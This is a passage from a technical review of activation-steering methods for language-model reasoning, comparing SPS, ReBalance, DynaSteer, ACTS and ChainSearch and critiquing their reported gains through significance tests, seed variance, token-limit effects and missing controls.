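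| Model and test | Pass@1, unsteered | Pass@1, SPS | Pass@4, unsteered | Pass@4, SPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME 2025 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 46.7 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, six math tests | 67.6 | 71.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, six math tests | 70.6 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 84.4 |

The Pass@4 gain for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 is four problems out of 30. Picking vectors at random makes the attempts differ, which alone can raise Pass@4 but doesn't obviously raise Pass@1.

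The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Every removal lowered the scores, and removing the match between the current activation and its region lowered them most, with a relative drop in Pass@4 of up to 5.0% in Qwen3-1.7B. This is the best evidence in any of these studies that the direction should depend on the state of the solution. But the regions may separate kinds of problem as much as early steps from late ones, so the result doesn't show that progress is the part of the state that matters.

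### Between too much reasoning and too little

A vector that discourages checking, such as SEAL's, always pushes the model in the same direction. Li, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking*, argue that a model can also think too little, settling on an approach before it has explored enough. Their method, ReBalance, uses the model's confidence to estimate whether it is overthinking or underthinking. It treats swings in confidence as a sign of overthinking and confidence that stays very high as a sign of underthinking.

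ReBalance averages the activations for each of the two states and builds one steering vector from the two averages. A control function then turns the current confidence into a coefficient that sets the size and sign of the edit, so the same vector can cut off a redundant check at one step and encourage exploration at another. The vector and the function have to fit the model, so Li, Tu and colleagues derive both from the model's own solutions to training problems. Their released vectors apply at layer 19 of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, layer 22 of the 7B version and layer 58 of QwQ-32B.

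The original ReBalance results show shorter reasoning and better accuracy across nine benchmarks and four models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. When Hou and colleagues ran ReBalance with its official code and default settings, it reduced token use in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, but accuracy rose in only 13 and fell in 9. All four models they tested improved on AIME 2025, the smallest from 17.3% to 24.4%, but did worse on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA-Diamond, a subset of GPQA, the 1.5B model wrote more tokens and its accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.7%, which is worse than guessing.

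Hou and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and the competing method might do better with tuning. But the pattern makes sense if the control function was fitted to what swings in confidence mean in mathematics, and they mean something else in programming or science.

### When the push is too strong

An adaptive rule can still choose an edit too strong for the model to handle. Sun and colleagues measured this with their vector s, which is the average activation before the answer minus the average activation before a step. Adding s makes solutions shorter, and subtracting it makes them longer. Adding it with a coefficient α of 1 would move the average activation before a step to the average before the answer.

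Accuracy changed by around one point at strengths up to about 0.4 in either direction. Solution length changed smoothly with strength up to about 0.8, and fewer than 1% of solutions looped at strengths of 0.5 or less. From about 0.8, the model began repeating the content of its steps without making progress. Solutions kept getting longer, so the edit would still appear to work on a chart of length alone.

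Shortening the reasoning can also lower accuracy. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of methods for efficient reasoning, describes earlier work in which subtracting vectors for reasoning length reduced both the amount of reasoning and the accuracy.

In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) tracked the damage over a much wider range of strengths. They compared four 16-bit models with their 8-bit and 4-bit quantized versions, which store weights with fewer bits to save memory. Their length vector is the mean difference between wordy and terse examples, scaled to a norm of 1. They counted an output as a failure if it reached the 2,048-token limit or became repetitive.

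| Model | Average activation length | Values of α with few failures | Most shortening before collapse | Largest safe α / activation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 30% | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 27% | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | −40 to 40 | 15% | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | −200 to 200 | 12% | 0.50 |

The edit lengthens outputs gradually at first. In Qwen, the median output grew from 203 to 258 tokens as α rose from 0 to 40. At α = 60, the median for the 4-bit version was 725 tokens in one run, counting only outputs that finished properly. At higher values of α, no outputs finish.

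The edit can shorten outputs by only 12% to 30% before a slightly stronger push makes the model stop immediately and write nothing. SEAL and Vitenko's vector shortened outputs more, but on reasoning models with many redundant checks to remove. The four models here are ordinary chat models whose answers are already short.

Quantization changed little of this. The failures began at about the same strengths in all three versions, and the steering vectors from the quantized models pointed in nearly the same direction as the originals, with cosine similarities of at least 0.989 at 8 bits and 0.945 at 4 bits. But one baseline, Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K without steering, fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits. Anyone who compared a steered 4-bit model with the 16-bit original would therefore mistake damage from quantization for an effect of the edit.

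The ranges are approximate because each strength was tested on only about ten prompts per run, repeated over five runs. Bhandari and Wade recommend tracking the failure rate as well as the average effect, since the average can look good right up to the collapse.

### Why one value of α doesn't suit every model

The largest safe steering strength can differ widely between models even when all the vectors have length 1. With Bhandari and Wade's vectors, it is 4 in Mistral and 200 in Gemma. *Learning to Ponder* (2025) recommends scaling vectors to length 1 as a way to make the strength consistent across layers and models.

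Much of the reason is that the models' activations differ in length. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model rescales it to a standard size. If one model's activations are ten times as long as another's, it takes a push ten times as large to have the same effect after rescaling. For a push at right angles to the activation, the angle θ by which the activation turns is given by

tan θ = α / ‖h‖

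Setting α = 4 turns an average activation by about 23 degrees in Llama and 21 in Mistral, but by only 0.9 in Qwen and 0.6 in Gemma. A strength near the limit for the first two models would barely affect the others. The same problem arises between layers of a single model, because the stream tends to get longer as each layer adds to it.

Dividing α by the activation's length, as Vitenko's formula in effect does, removes most but not all of the difference. The safe limit in the last column of the table still ranges from 0.15 to 0.85. Models evidently differ in how sensitive they are to edits of the same relative size, so even a relative strength needs testing on each new model.

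The papers also define α differently, which adds to the problem. In PAIR and SPS, α multiplies a vector of length 1, with maximums of 5 and 1 respectively, but the two methods edit different layers of different models. Sun and colleagues' α of 0.8 is a fraction of the distance between two average activations. If Qwen3's activations are about as long as those Bhandari and Wade measured in Qwen2.5-7B, SPS's maximum push of 1 is less than half a percent of the activation's length, compared with the 6% to 7% that Zhang, Ma and colleagues used at uncertain tokens.

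## Checking whether a gain in accuracy is real

A steered model may outscore an unsteered one because it reasoned better, by chance, or because it finished more answers before the token limit. DynaSteer is a good case for studying how to distinguish these explanations, because Wang and colleagues tested it on three models and five benchmarks and published detailed ablations (tests with one part of the method removed).

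The table compares DynaSteer with an unsteered run and with the best of four alternatives. Three of these edit activations: Li and colleagues' 2023 method and two newer ones, ACT and DRESS, which adapt the strength of the edit. The fourth inserts the word "Wait" where the model is uncertain. MBPP+ is another set of short Python problems, and its scores are consistent with a total of 378 problems. Scores are in percent, and the last two columns give the differences as numbers of problems.

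| Model | Test | Unsteered | Best alternative | DynaSteer | More solved than unsteered | More solved than best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | GSM8K | 79.6 | 81.7 | 82.9 | 43 | 15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 69.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 | 28 | 10 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AMC23 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HumanEval+ | 65.2 | 65.9 | 67.7 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MBPP+ | 50.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 16 | 12 |
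| Llama3.2-3B | GSM8K | 80.1 | 80.3 | 81.4 | 16 | 14 |
| Llama3.2-3B | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 23 | 18 |
| Llama3.2-3B | AMC23 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 3 | 1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | HumanEval+ | 47.6 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama3.2-3B | MBPP+ | 50.5 | 52.7 | 54.5 | 15 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 92.5 | 92.8 | 94.4 | 25 | 21 |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | AMC23 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 3 | 1 |
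| Qwen3-8B | HumanEval+ | 79.9 | 80.5 | 81.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | MBPP+ | 61.9 | 63.8 | 65.6 | 14 | 7 |

DynaSteer came first in all fifteen comparisons. The programming results are encouraging because its directions come from mathematics problems.

### Turning percentages into problems

Wang and colleagues report that DynaSteer's average relative improvement over the next-best method in mathematics is 4.36%, and that the largest is 11.76%, on AMC23. That largest improvement is an increase in accuracy from 42.5% to 47.5%, or two problems out of 40. DynaSteer's three leads on AMC23 are two problems, one problem and one problem, and these four problems account for more than half of the 4.36% average. Without AMC23, the average would be 2.7%.

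The standard error estimates how much a score would vary if the test used a different sample of similar problems. For a model that gets a fraction p of n problems right, it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For an accuracy near 75% on MATH-500, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points. On AMC23 it is about 7.9 points, so the 7.5-point gain there is smaller than one standard error.

When two scores come from separate sets of problems, the standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500, this standard error is 2.8 points and the gain is 5.6, which is at the usual threshold for significance (p ≈ 0.05). For Qwen3-8B, the gain of 2.2 points is about equal to the standard error of the difference, so this calculation can't distinguish it from no gain.

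### Counting repaired and broken answers

That calculation wastes information, because both runs use the same problems. Most easy problems are right in both runs and most hard ones are wrong in both, so they reveal nothing about the edit. The useful problems are those whose outcome changed. If the edit repaired b wrong answers and broke c right ones, a simple test is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Values of z above about 2 are unlikely if the edit is as likely to break an answer as to repair one.

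The 28 extra problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved on MATH-500 could come from 40 repairs and 12 breakages or from 128 repairs and 100 breakages. The two averages would be the same either way. A split as uneven as 40 to 12 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times (z = 3.9), while one as uneven as 128 to 100 would occur about 7% of the time (z = 1.9).

The counts also show whether a gate is worth adding, since a gate helps most when an edit breaks many answers. Wang and colleagues don't report them, although preventing damage to correct reasoning is one of their main reasons for using the Fisher direction. On AMC23, even the best case, with three answers repaired and none broken, would be weak evidence. If each change were equally likely to help or hurt, all three would help one time in eight.

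Combining the five tests makes it easier to distinguish a real gain from chance. Qwen3-1.7B solved 1,803 of the 2,401 problems with DynaSteer and 1,709 without it, a gain of 3.9 points. This gain is significant (p ≈ 0.002) even when the runs are treated as if they used different problems, which usually overstates the uncertainty. The totals rose by 2.8 points for the Llama model (p ≈ 0.04) and 2.3 points for Qwen3-8B (p ≈ 0.02). Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains over the unsteered models. The evidence that DynaSteer beats other steering methods is weaker. On Qwen3-1.7B, it solved 44 more problems than ACT, but by the same calculation, a gap that large would arise about 15% of the time between equally good methods.

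### Running the test more than once

A model that samples its tokens can also score differently each time it is run on the same test. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each (a seed is the number that determines the random choices made in sampling). Scores varied by up to 13 points on AMC23 and 15 on AIME24. In their final comparison, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 71.5% on AMC23, with a standard deviation between runs of 3.9 points, compared with 0.3 on MATH-500.

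If the score from a single run has a standard deviation of 3.9 points, the difference between two such runs has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, so a gain of 7.5 points on AMC23 would not be unusual even if the edit had no effect. Every AMC23 score for DynaSteer is a multiple of 2.5 points, which is consistent with a single run, and Wang and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs. Their MATH-500 results are probably less affected by this problem.

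Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend using at least ten seeds on small benchmarks. Reinforcement learning had reportedly improved the Open-RS family of models by 10% to 15% on several mathematics tests, but when they reran the tests, they found no significant improvement over the original model. Even switching computing clusters changed some AIME24 scores by up to 8 points.

Fewer than ten runs may not be enough. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) warns that two sets of five runs on AIME 2025 can lead to different conclusions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training models to reason in Greek, estimates that it would need about 11 seeds per condition to confirm a difference of 6.3 points and about 40 to confirm one of 3.2 points. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many runs because the error shrinks with the square root of the number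 of runs. In the Greek study, checking results across seeds overturned five conclusions that the researchers had already written down.

Choosing settings by their test scores can inflate the reported accuracy, and repeating the runs doesn't correct for this. Wang and colleagues varied the number of groups, the strength of the edit and the number of attention heads. All three sweeps peak at 74.8%, which is also the published MATH-500 score for Qwen3-1.7B, so the sweeps were apparently run on the test problems. The score was 72.8% with one group, 74.8% with five and 72.4% with eight. If ten settings were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the highest score would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Choosing the settings on separate problems would avoid this bias.

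### Controls for other explanations

Suppose the gain survives all these checks. Something about the steered run helped, but it might not be the direction of the vector. Five controls would test the main alternatives:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Included for DynaSteer? |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors of equal size, applied at the same places | Any disturbance there helps | No |
| Rollback with no edit | A second draft helps | No, but a very weak edit comes close |
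| Inserting the word that the edit changed | The new word is enough without the edit | No, but "Wait" tests one fixed word |
| A different instruction in the prompt | Asking the model works as well | No |
| An unsteered run with equal compute | The extra computation helps | No, but the study counts the extra tokens |

The most important omission is a comparison with random vectors. DynaSteer acts where the model is uncertain, so a small edit in almost any direction could change the next word. A good test would use many random vectors, because a single one might help or hurt by chance, and would tune their strength as carefully as the real vector's.

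The weak edit is reassuring about rollback, since it gained only three problems on MATH-500.

Inserting "Wait" interrupts the model at about the same points as DynaSteer but doesn't edit the activations. On MATH-500, it gained ten problems with Qwen3-1.7B, lost eight with the Llama model and gained one with Qwen3-8B. So interrupting the model at uncertain points doesn't by itself account for DynaSteer's results. But "Wait" usually leads the model to check its work, while DynaSteer's edit might lead it to write "identity" instead of "values". In REACT's safety experiment, one particular word accounted for nearly all of the gain, and "Wait" would not have worked in its place.

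All the mathematics runs used the same prompt, which already asks for a step-by-step solution. A short instruction to look for known identities or check a function's domain might fix some of the mistakes in the paper's examples, and it would take almost no effort to test. A one-line instruction to reflect less, tried by Zhuang and colleagues, produced about a third of their method's total gain.

Extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain in accuracy, because the discarded drafts contain too few tokens for a second attempt at most problems. An equal-compute test matters much more for methods that run a second model or generate several solutions.

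Some of the study's other comparisons are less informative. Wang and colleagues also compared DynaSteer with ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing facts stored in a model, and with two truthfulness methods, TruthX and TruthFlow. ROME and MEMIT did worse than the unsteered model on all five tests, and the other two did worse on four of the five. DynaSteer could therefore beat these methods on most of the tests without improving on the unsteered model.

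DynaSteer raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 37.4% to 55.4% on HotpotQA and from 31.6% to 52.3% on 2WikiQA, two tests whose questions require combining several facts. These are by far the largest gains in the study. But the three older steering methods also raised the model's accuracy on these tests by 9.7 to 17.2 points, though they added at most 5 points to its mathematics scores. The unsteered model may have had a simple problem, such as answering in the wrong format, that almost any edit reduced. Reading a sample of its wrong answers would show whether it did.

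### Which parts of DynaSteer matter

These are the ablation results for Qwen3-1.7B, in percent:

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.9 | 74.8 | 47.5 | 67.7 | 54.5 |
| Tokens instead of sentences | 81.3 | 71.8 | 37.5 | 64.6 | 48.9 |
| One group instead of several | 81.7 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 66.5 | 53.2 |
| Mean difference instead of Fisher direction | 81.5 | 72.6 | 42.5 | 65.9 | 52.9 |
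| Edit regardless of entropy | 81.7 | 75.2 | 45.0 | 67.1 | 55.6 |
| Edit late sentences too | 82.9 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 67.7 | 54.5 |

Working with tokens instead of sentences lowered scores the most, leaving the model worse than with no steering on AMC23 and both programming tests. Replacing the Fisher direction with the mean difference lowered the score on every test, and the model solved 40 fewer of the 2,401 problems in total. That is only 1.7 percentage points, and the settings may have suited the Fisher direction better, but the drop on every test is some evidence that the Fisher direction works better.

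Removing entropy monitoring, so that the program also edits confident sentences, hardly changed the total number of problems solved. The model solved 15 fewer problems on GSM8K but two more on MATH-500 and four more on MBPP+. Wang and colleagues explain that edits to confident sentences have little effect because the model's output is hard to change there. This is plausible, but it means that DynaSteer's accuracy doesn't depend on restricting edits to high-entropy sentences, and that the monitoring mainly saves computation.

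The paper says monitoring reduces "inference token consumption" by about 56%, but this is the average reduction in the extra tokens from rollback, not in all the tokens the model writes. The reduction was about 90% on the two programming tests, 54% on MATH-500 and 19% on AMC23. On MATH-500, the extra tokens fell from 233 to 107 per problem. If an ordinary solution took 1,000 tokens, the total would fall from 1,233 to 1,107, or about 10%. The 52% figure for stopping edits after the early sentences is an average over only the three mathematics tests, since this rule saved nothing in programming.

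These scores also depend only on the final answer, so they can count a solution with faulty reasoning as a success, as examples in the appendix show. One problem is to find how many integers k from −500 to 500 give log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) exactly one real solution. The steered model gives the correct answer, 501, but its reasoning includes the false claim that there is exactly one valid solution when k is between 4 and 8. The equation reduces to x² + (4 − k)x + 4 = 0, which has no real roots for those values. If the claim were true, the count would be 504.

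### When the token limit determines the score

A solution cut off at the token limit counts as wrong, so accuracy equals the share of solutions that finish times the accuracy of those that do.

Suppose a length limit cuts off 30% of a model's solutions, and 85% of the rest are correct. The model scores 0.70 × 85%, or 59.5%. A vector that makes the model write less might reduce the share cut off to 10%. If the accuracy of finished solutions stays at 85%, the score rises to 76.5%. The whole 17-point gain comes from shorter solutions, so it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

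This example is close to the main result of Zhuang and colleagues, who used steering to raise R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 60.8% to 78.4% on MATH-500 with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The same model scored 84.9% without steering when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Xia, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured 83.6% in *Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning*. Both scores are higher than the steered model's 78.4%.

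The same is true of DeepScaleR, another 1.5B model. It scored 81.2% with steering at the low limit, but Hochlehnert and colleagues got 87.8% without steering at the high one. Part of the difference may be because Zhuang and colleagues always took the most probable token, while Hochlehnert and colleagues sampled. SEAL's baseline has a similar problem. Even with SEAL, the 1.5B model scored only 78.0% on MATH-500, which is lower than it can score without steering when the limit is high enough.

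A vector that raises accuracy under a 4,096-token limit is useful to anyone who can't use more tokens. But the gain shouldn't count as evidence that steering makes the model better at mathematics, because the model may only be finishing more of its answers. To separate the two effects, researchers can report how many answers the model left unfinished with and without steering, and repeat the test with a limit that almost no solution reaches. Comparing only the finished answers isn't enough, because the problems that a model finishes tend to be easier.

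### Thinking mode and DynaSteer's baseline

Wang and colleagues don't state a token limit, so readers can't directly check DynaSteer for this problem. But their unsteered Qwen3-8B scored 84.0% on MATH-500, while Xia and colleagues measured 97.2% for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens. That gap is six times DynaSteer's gain of 2.2 points.

The most likely reason is that Qwen3 models have two modes. In thinking mode, they write a long chain of thought in a marked block before replying. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that turning this mode off puts an empty block at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it. When Xia and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with an empty block, it scored 86.0% on MATH-500 and 65.3% on a set of AMC problems from 2022 and 2023, close to DynaSteer's baselines of 84.0% on MATH-500 and 65.0% on AMC23.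 DynaSteer's sample solutions also look like direct replies, with headings such as "Step 1". However, a low token limit in thinking mode could produce similar scores, so the match doesn't prove that DynaSteer's baselines were run with thinking mode off.

The developer's figures show a similar difference between the modes. In *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-32B scores 97.2% on MATH-500 with thinking and 88.6% without, both with a limit of 32,768 tokens.

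If DynaSteer's models were in direct mode, its gains are real improvements to short step-by-step solutions. But a user who wanted better answers from Qwen3-8B could turn on thinking mode, which raised accuracy by about 11 points in Xia and colleagues' tests, though the model wrote about five times as many tokens. That would leave DynaSteer only 14 wrong answers to fix on MATH-500. Nobody has tested whether it can fix them, or whether its rule about early sentences works for chains of thought several thousand tokens long.

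### Comparison with training

Wang and colleagues also compared DynaSteer with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a solution based on how it compares with other attempts at the same problem. GRPO reached 84.6%, a reported improvement of 6.4%, and DynaSteer reached 82.3%, an improvement of 4.0%. The researchers say the experimental settings were identical but don't name the model or the test. The figures imply an unsteered score of 78% to 80%. The 82.3% doesn't match any DynaSteer score in the main results.

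If its reported results are accurate, DynaSteer achieved a little over 60% of the gain from training. Wang and colleagues think it fell short because correct reasoning depends on nonlinear features that a fixed vector can't capture. But Sinii and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train constant vectors that recovered at least 80% of the gain from full training. This suggests that DynaSteer's main weakness may be how it finds its directions rather than its use of vectors. The two studies used different models and baselines, so a direct comparison would be worth running.

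DynaSteer takes fewer computing resources to prepare than GRPO, which needed about 160 GB of GPU memory and up to 15 hours. All of DynaSteer's experiments ran on a single 80 GB GPU. However, DynaSteer also has to generate the rollouts for its labels, and the study doesn't report how long that takes.

### Steering with text instead of activations

ACTS (Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering), which Xia and colleagues released in June 2026, controls a model's reasoning without editing activations. A second model, a controller with four billion parameters, reads each paragraph as the reasoning model finishes it. The controller picks one of seven strategies, such as planning, calculating, checking or concluding, and writes a short opening for the next paragraph, such as "Wait, let me verify" for a check. The reasoning model then continues from those words.

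The researchers trained the controller on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, labeled with the strategy and opening phrase of each paragraph. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using a budget of thinking tokens. A correct answer earns 1, minus half the fraction by which the solution exceeds its budget. A wrong answer loses half the fraction by which the solution is over or under its budget, so the controller is penalized for giving up early on an unsolved problem. Training doesn't change the reasoning model.

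The table gives accuracy in percent, with average tokens in parentheses. The token counts for ACTS include the controller's.

| Model | Test | Unsteered | ACTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 83.6 (5,428) | 82.8 (2,532) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME24 | 28.0 (16,776) | 36.7 (10,417) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GPQA-Diamond | 18.2 (9,285) | 30.1 (3,766) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 92.6 (4,339) | 85.2 (1,866) |
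| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME24 | 51.3 (13,031) | 60.0 (8,200) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GPQA-Diamond | 38.9 (8,422) | 46.8 (4,404) |
| Qwen3-8B | MATH-500 | 97.2 (5,474) | 95.2 (3,448) |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME24 | 76.0 (14,880) | 73.3 (11,198) |
| Qwen3-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 58.8 (9,654) | 58.6 (6,615) |

The unsteered models had room for most solutions within the limit of 32,768 tokens, so this test is fairer than one with a limit of 4,096. ACTS saved many tokens but reduced accuracy on MATH-500 in all three models. Its gains on AIME24 are more convincing because they average five runs. They still need confirmation, since Xia and colleagues picked each budget from a range they had tried on the test. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.5B model started below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may come from giving usable answers more often.

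As a control, ACTS forced an early version of its controller, from before reinforcement learning, to use random strategies. On AIME24 with the 7B model and a budget of about 10,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 56.7% to 41.3%, below the unsteered model's 51.3%. Keeping the chosen strategies but always opening them with the most common phrase gave 49.3%. Both the strategy and the exact wording therefore seem to matter.

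Xia and colleagues also sorted problems by whether the model solved them with and without ACTS, but they reported each group's share of the tokens saved, not its number of problems. Problems that the model solved only without ACTS account for less than 5% of the savings. There could still be many of them, because each might save very few tokens. In the main results, the 7B model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 7.4 points with ACTS, so it must have lost at least 37 correct answers there.

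Token counts can also understate the computation a controller uses. With the 1.5B model, ACTS generated about half as many tokens on MATH-500 as the unsteered model, but many came from a controller more than twice the size of the reasoning model. The researchers estimate that total computation was 99% of the unsteered model's, compared with 74% for the 7B and 8B models.

No experiment has compared ACTS with DynaSteer on the same model in the same mode. ACTS shows that text alone can change the course of reasoning, so a method that needs access to activations should either be more accurate than ACTS or use less compute.

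### Small models and saturated tests

DynaSteer raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 points in Qwen3-1.7B and by 2.2 points in Qwen3-8B, but the larger model had fewer mistakes to fix. DynaSteer reduced the number of wrong answers by 18% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one. On GSM8K, the reductions were 16% and 25%. These results show no clear trend in how well steering works as models get larger, though they cover only a narrow range of sizes.

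Stronger models need harder tests. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 98.8% on MATH-500, or six wrong answers, and the strongest models have improved much since that report came out in May 2025. Even a perfect edit could add only 1.2 points to that score, which is less than many of the accidental differences described above. MATH-500 is too easy to measure improvement in a leading model, though it still works for a 1.7B model answering directly.

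Xia and colleagues tested only reasoning models with up to 8 billion parameters and say that larger ones were beyond their computing budget. Vitenko's vector worked in a model with 235 billion parameters, but it reduced the number of tokens used instead of raising accuracy.

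## Why a readable correctness signal may fail to steer

Probes can often predict from a model's activations whether its reasoning will end in the right answer. DynaSteer pushes activations toward those that lead to right answers, and its scores rose on every test. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) tried the same approach on a model with 3 million parameters, small enough to test edits in nearly every part of it. Their probes worked well, but none of the directions they pushed activations along reliably improved the model's answers.

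### A game where a program can check every step

Their task, ChainSearch, adapts the numbers round of the game show *Countdown*. The player gets six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Each move adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two of the numbers and replaces them with the result, which must be a positive whole number. The player doesn't need to use all six. ChainSearch also has a BACK move, not in the original game, which returns to an earlier set of numbers.

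One training example has the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and the target 425. The written solution first tries 6 × 75 = 450 and then goes BACK. It then calculates 10 × 50 = 500 and 500 − 75 = 425, and ends with the expression (10 × 50) − 75.

Unlike in most mathematics problems, a program can work out exactly whether the target is still reachable from any set of numbers. For example, if only 3 and 10 remain, no move can make 425. DynaSteer has to estimate reachability from ten rollouts.

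Nwadike and colleagues mistakenly describe the 450 in their example as a dead end. The remaining numbers, 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450, can still make 425, since 50 ÷ 10 = 5, 5 × 3 = 15, 15 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. If their labels contain the same kind of error, the reachability probes were trained on noisy data. The final-answer labels avoid this problem because checking them only requires evaluating an expression.

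The model learned the format from about 7 million random games, then learned to solve games from about 808,000 solutions produced by a search program that imitates human strategies. It gave a correct expression in 71% of test games, so there are many successes and failures to compare.

### The probes worked and the edits didn't

The researchers looked for directions at 41 places in the model and at each important kind of token, such as an operator, a result or BACK. They used two labels, whether the target was still reachable and whether the final answer was correct, and three ways of finding a direction:

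- the weights of a linear probe
- the mean difference
- a vector trained directly to make a correct final answer more likely

Probes predicted the final answer better than chance early in a solution, and their AUROC reached about 0.94 by the end. In the attention heads, the probe and mean-difference directions also stayed similar from one token to the next, as they should if the model represents correctness consistently.

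The researchers chose the steering settings on separate problems, then ran the same 256 games with and without the edit. Steering attention heads with the mean difference fixed 5 wrong answers and broke 4 right ones. The trained vector fixed 5 and broke 3. Using the probe's direction on all 22 heads fixed 3 and broke 7. Heads chosen for how well they separated the two classes did no better than random heads.

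In a test with 512 games, the researchers edited the model's activations once before the first move, before every move, or before every move and after each new set of numbers. More frequent editing changed more answers, but most of the additional changes were for the worse. The edits also changed the length of solutions and the number of BACK moves, so they did affect the model's behavior.

These counts are too small to rule out a modest benefit. The 5 repairs and 3 breakages give a net gain of 2 games, with a standard error of about √8, or 2.8. That is consistent with a true gain of up to about 7 games, or 3 percentage points, which is about the size of DynaSteer's overall gains. The evidence that the probe's direction causes harm is also weak, since a split as uneven as 3 to 7 would occur by chance about a third of the time.

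The edits may also have had the wrong strength. The published comparison of strengths uses only 16 games per setting. If an edit changes 3% of answers, it will usually change none of the 16, so the comparison can't show which strength is best. The researchers also tested 236 combinations of method, place, position and strength on new games and found no consistent benefit, which is a stronger argument against a useful direction.

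### Reading a consequence instead of a cause

The AUROC of 0.94 comes from the end of the solution, where the model has already written most or all of its answer. A probe there can detect whether the answer is right, but an edit that late has little left to change, as in REACT.

Early in the solution, a probe could predict success by recognizing easy games. With the numbers 1, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 100, a target of 101 takes one calculation (100 + 1), while one solution for 103 takes five. A direction from hard games to easy ones would predict success, but adding it to the activations wouldn't make 103 easier to reach. In the PAIR study, correctness probes fell almost to chance when used to rank different solutions to the same question. Nwadike and colleagues didn't make this comparison, so it's unclear how much of their early signal only reflects difficulty.

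They also tried reversing the mean difference. If the model used this direction to choose good moves, pushing the other way should have produced more bad ones. Neither sign was consistently better. That would be expected if the direction only tracks success, but also if the push was too weak to matter.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar gap in medicine, where fixed steering vectors didn't correct failures that could be read from the activations. It also cites 2025 work by Da Silva and colleagues, who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still encode uncertainty.

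### The right move differs from state to state

A single vector may also fail because each solution needs a different correction, as with the robe and candle problems. In the game above, a good first move is 10 × 50. In a game with the numbers 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50 and the target 202, a good first move is 8 × 25, which leaves only 2 to add. Averaging over thousands of games removes most of what is specific to each one and leaves what correct solutions have in common, such as fewer BACK moves.

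The effect of averaging is easy to calculate. Suppose a researcher has many pairs of correct and incorrect examples and scales the difference for each pair to length 1. If two of these differences have an average cosine similarity of c, the squared length of their overall average is

1/n + (1 − 1/n)c

where n is the number of pairs. With many pairs this is close to c, and the average cosine similarity between one difference and the resulting steering vector is about √c. If c is 0.64, the vector typically has a similarity of 0.8 with the change an individual example needs. If c is 0.04, the similarity is only 0.2, so the push is almost at right angles to the needed change.

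This agreement can help predict whether steering will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that steering was more reliable on datasets where the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions, and on datasets where the two classes were better separated along the steering vector. A researcher can measure both before running the steered model. Agreement is probably high for refusals and tone, and low for correct reasoning.

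ChainSearch doesn't provide this measurement. Nwadike and colleagues used the same formula to compare directions from different positions in the solution, each already averaged over many games. High agreement between these averages shows that the average is stable, but individual games may still need different changes.

Training a vector directly on correct answers may not avoid the problem, because the training in this study had a different aim from the test. The researchers kept the model's original solution fixed and adjusted the vector to make a correct final expression more likely after it. When the model had failed, they took the correct expression from the search program, even though the model's own solution might never have come near it. The vector would therefore have to produce (10 × 50) − 75 after one failed attempt and 2 + (8 × 25) after another. In the test, the model had to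 try different moves, which training never let it do.

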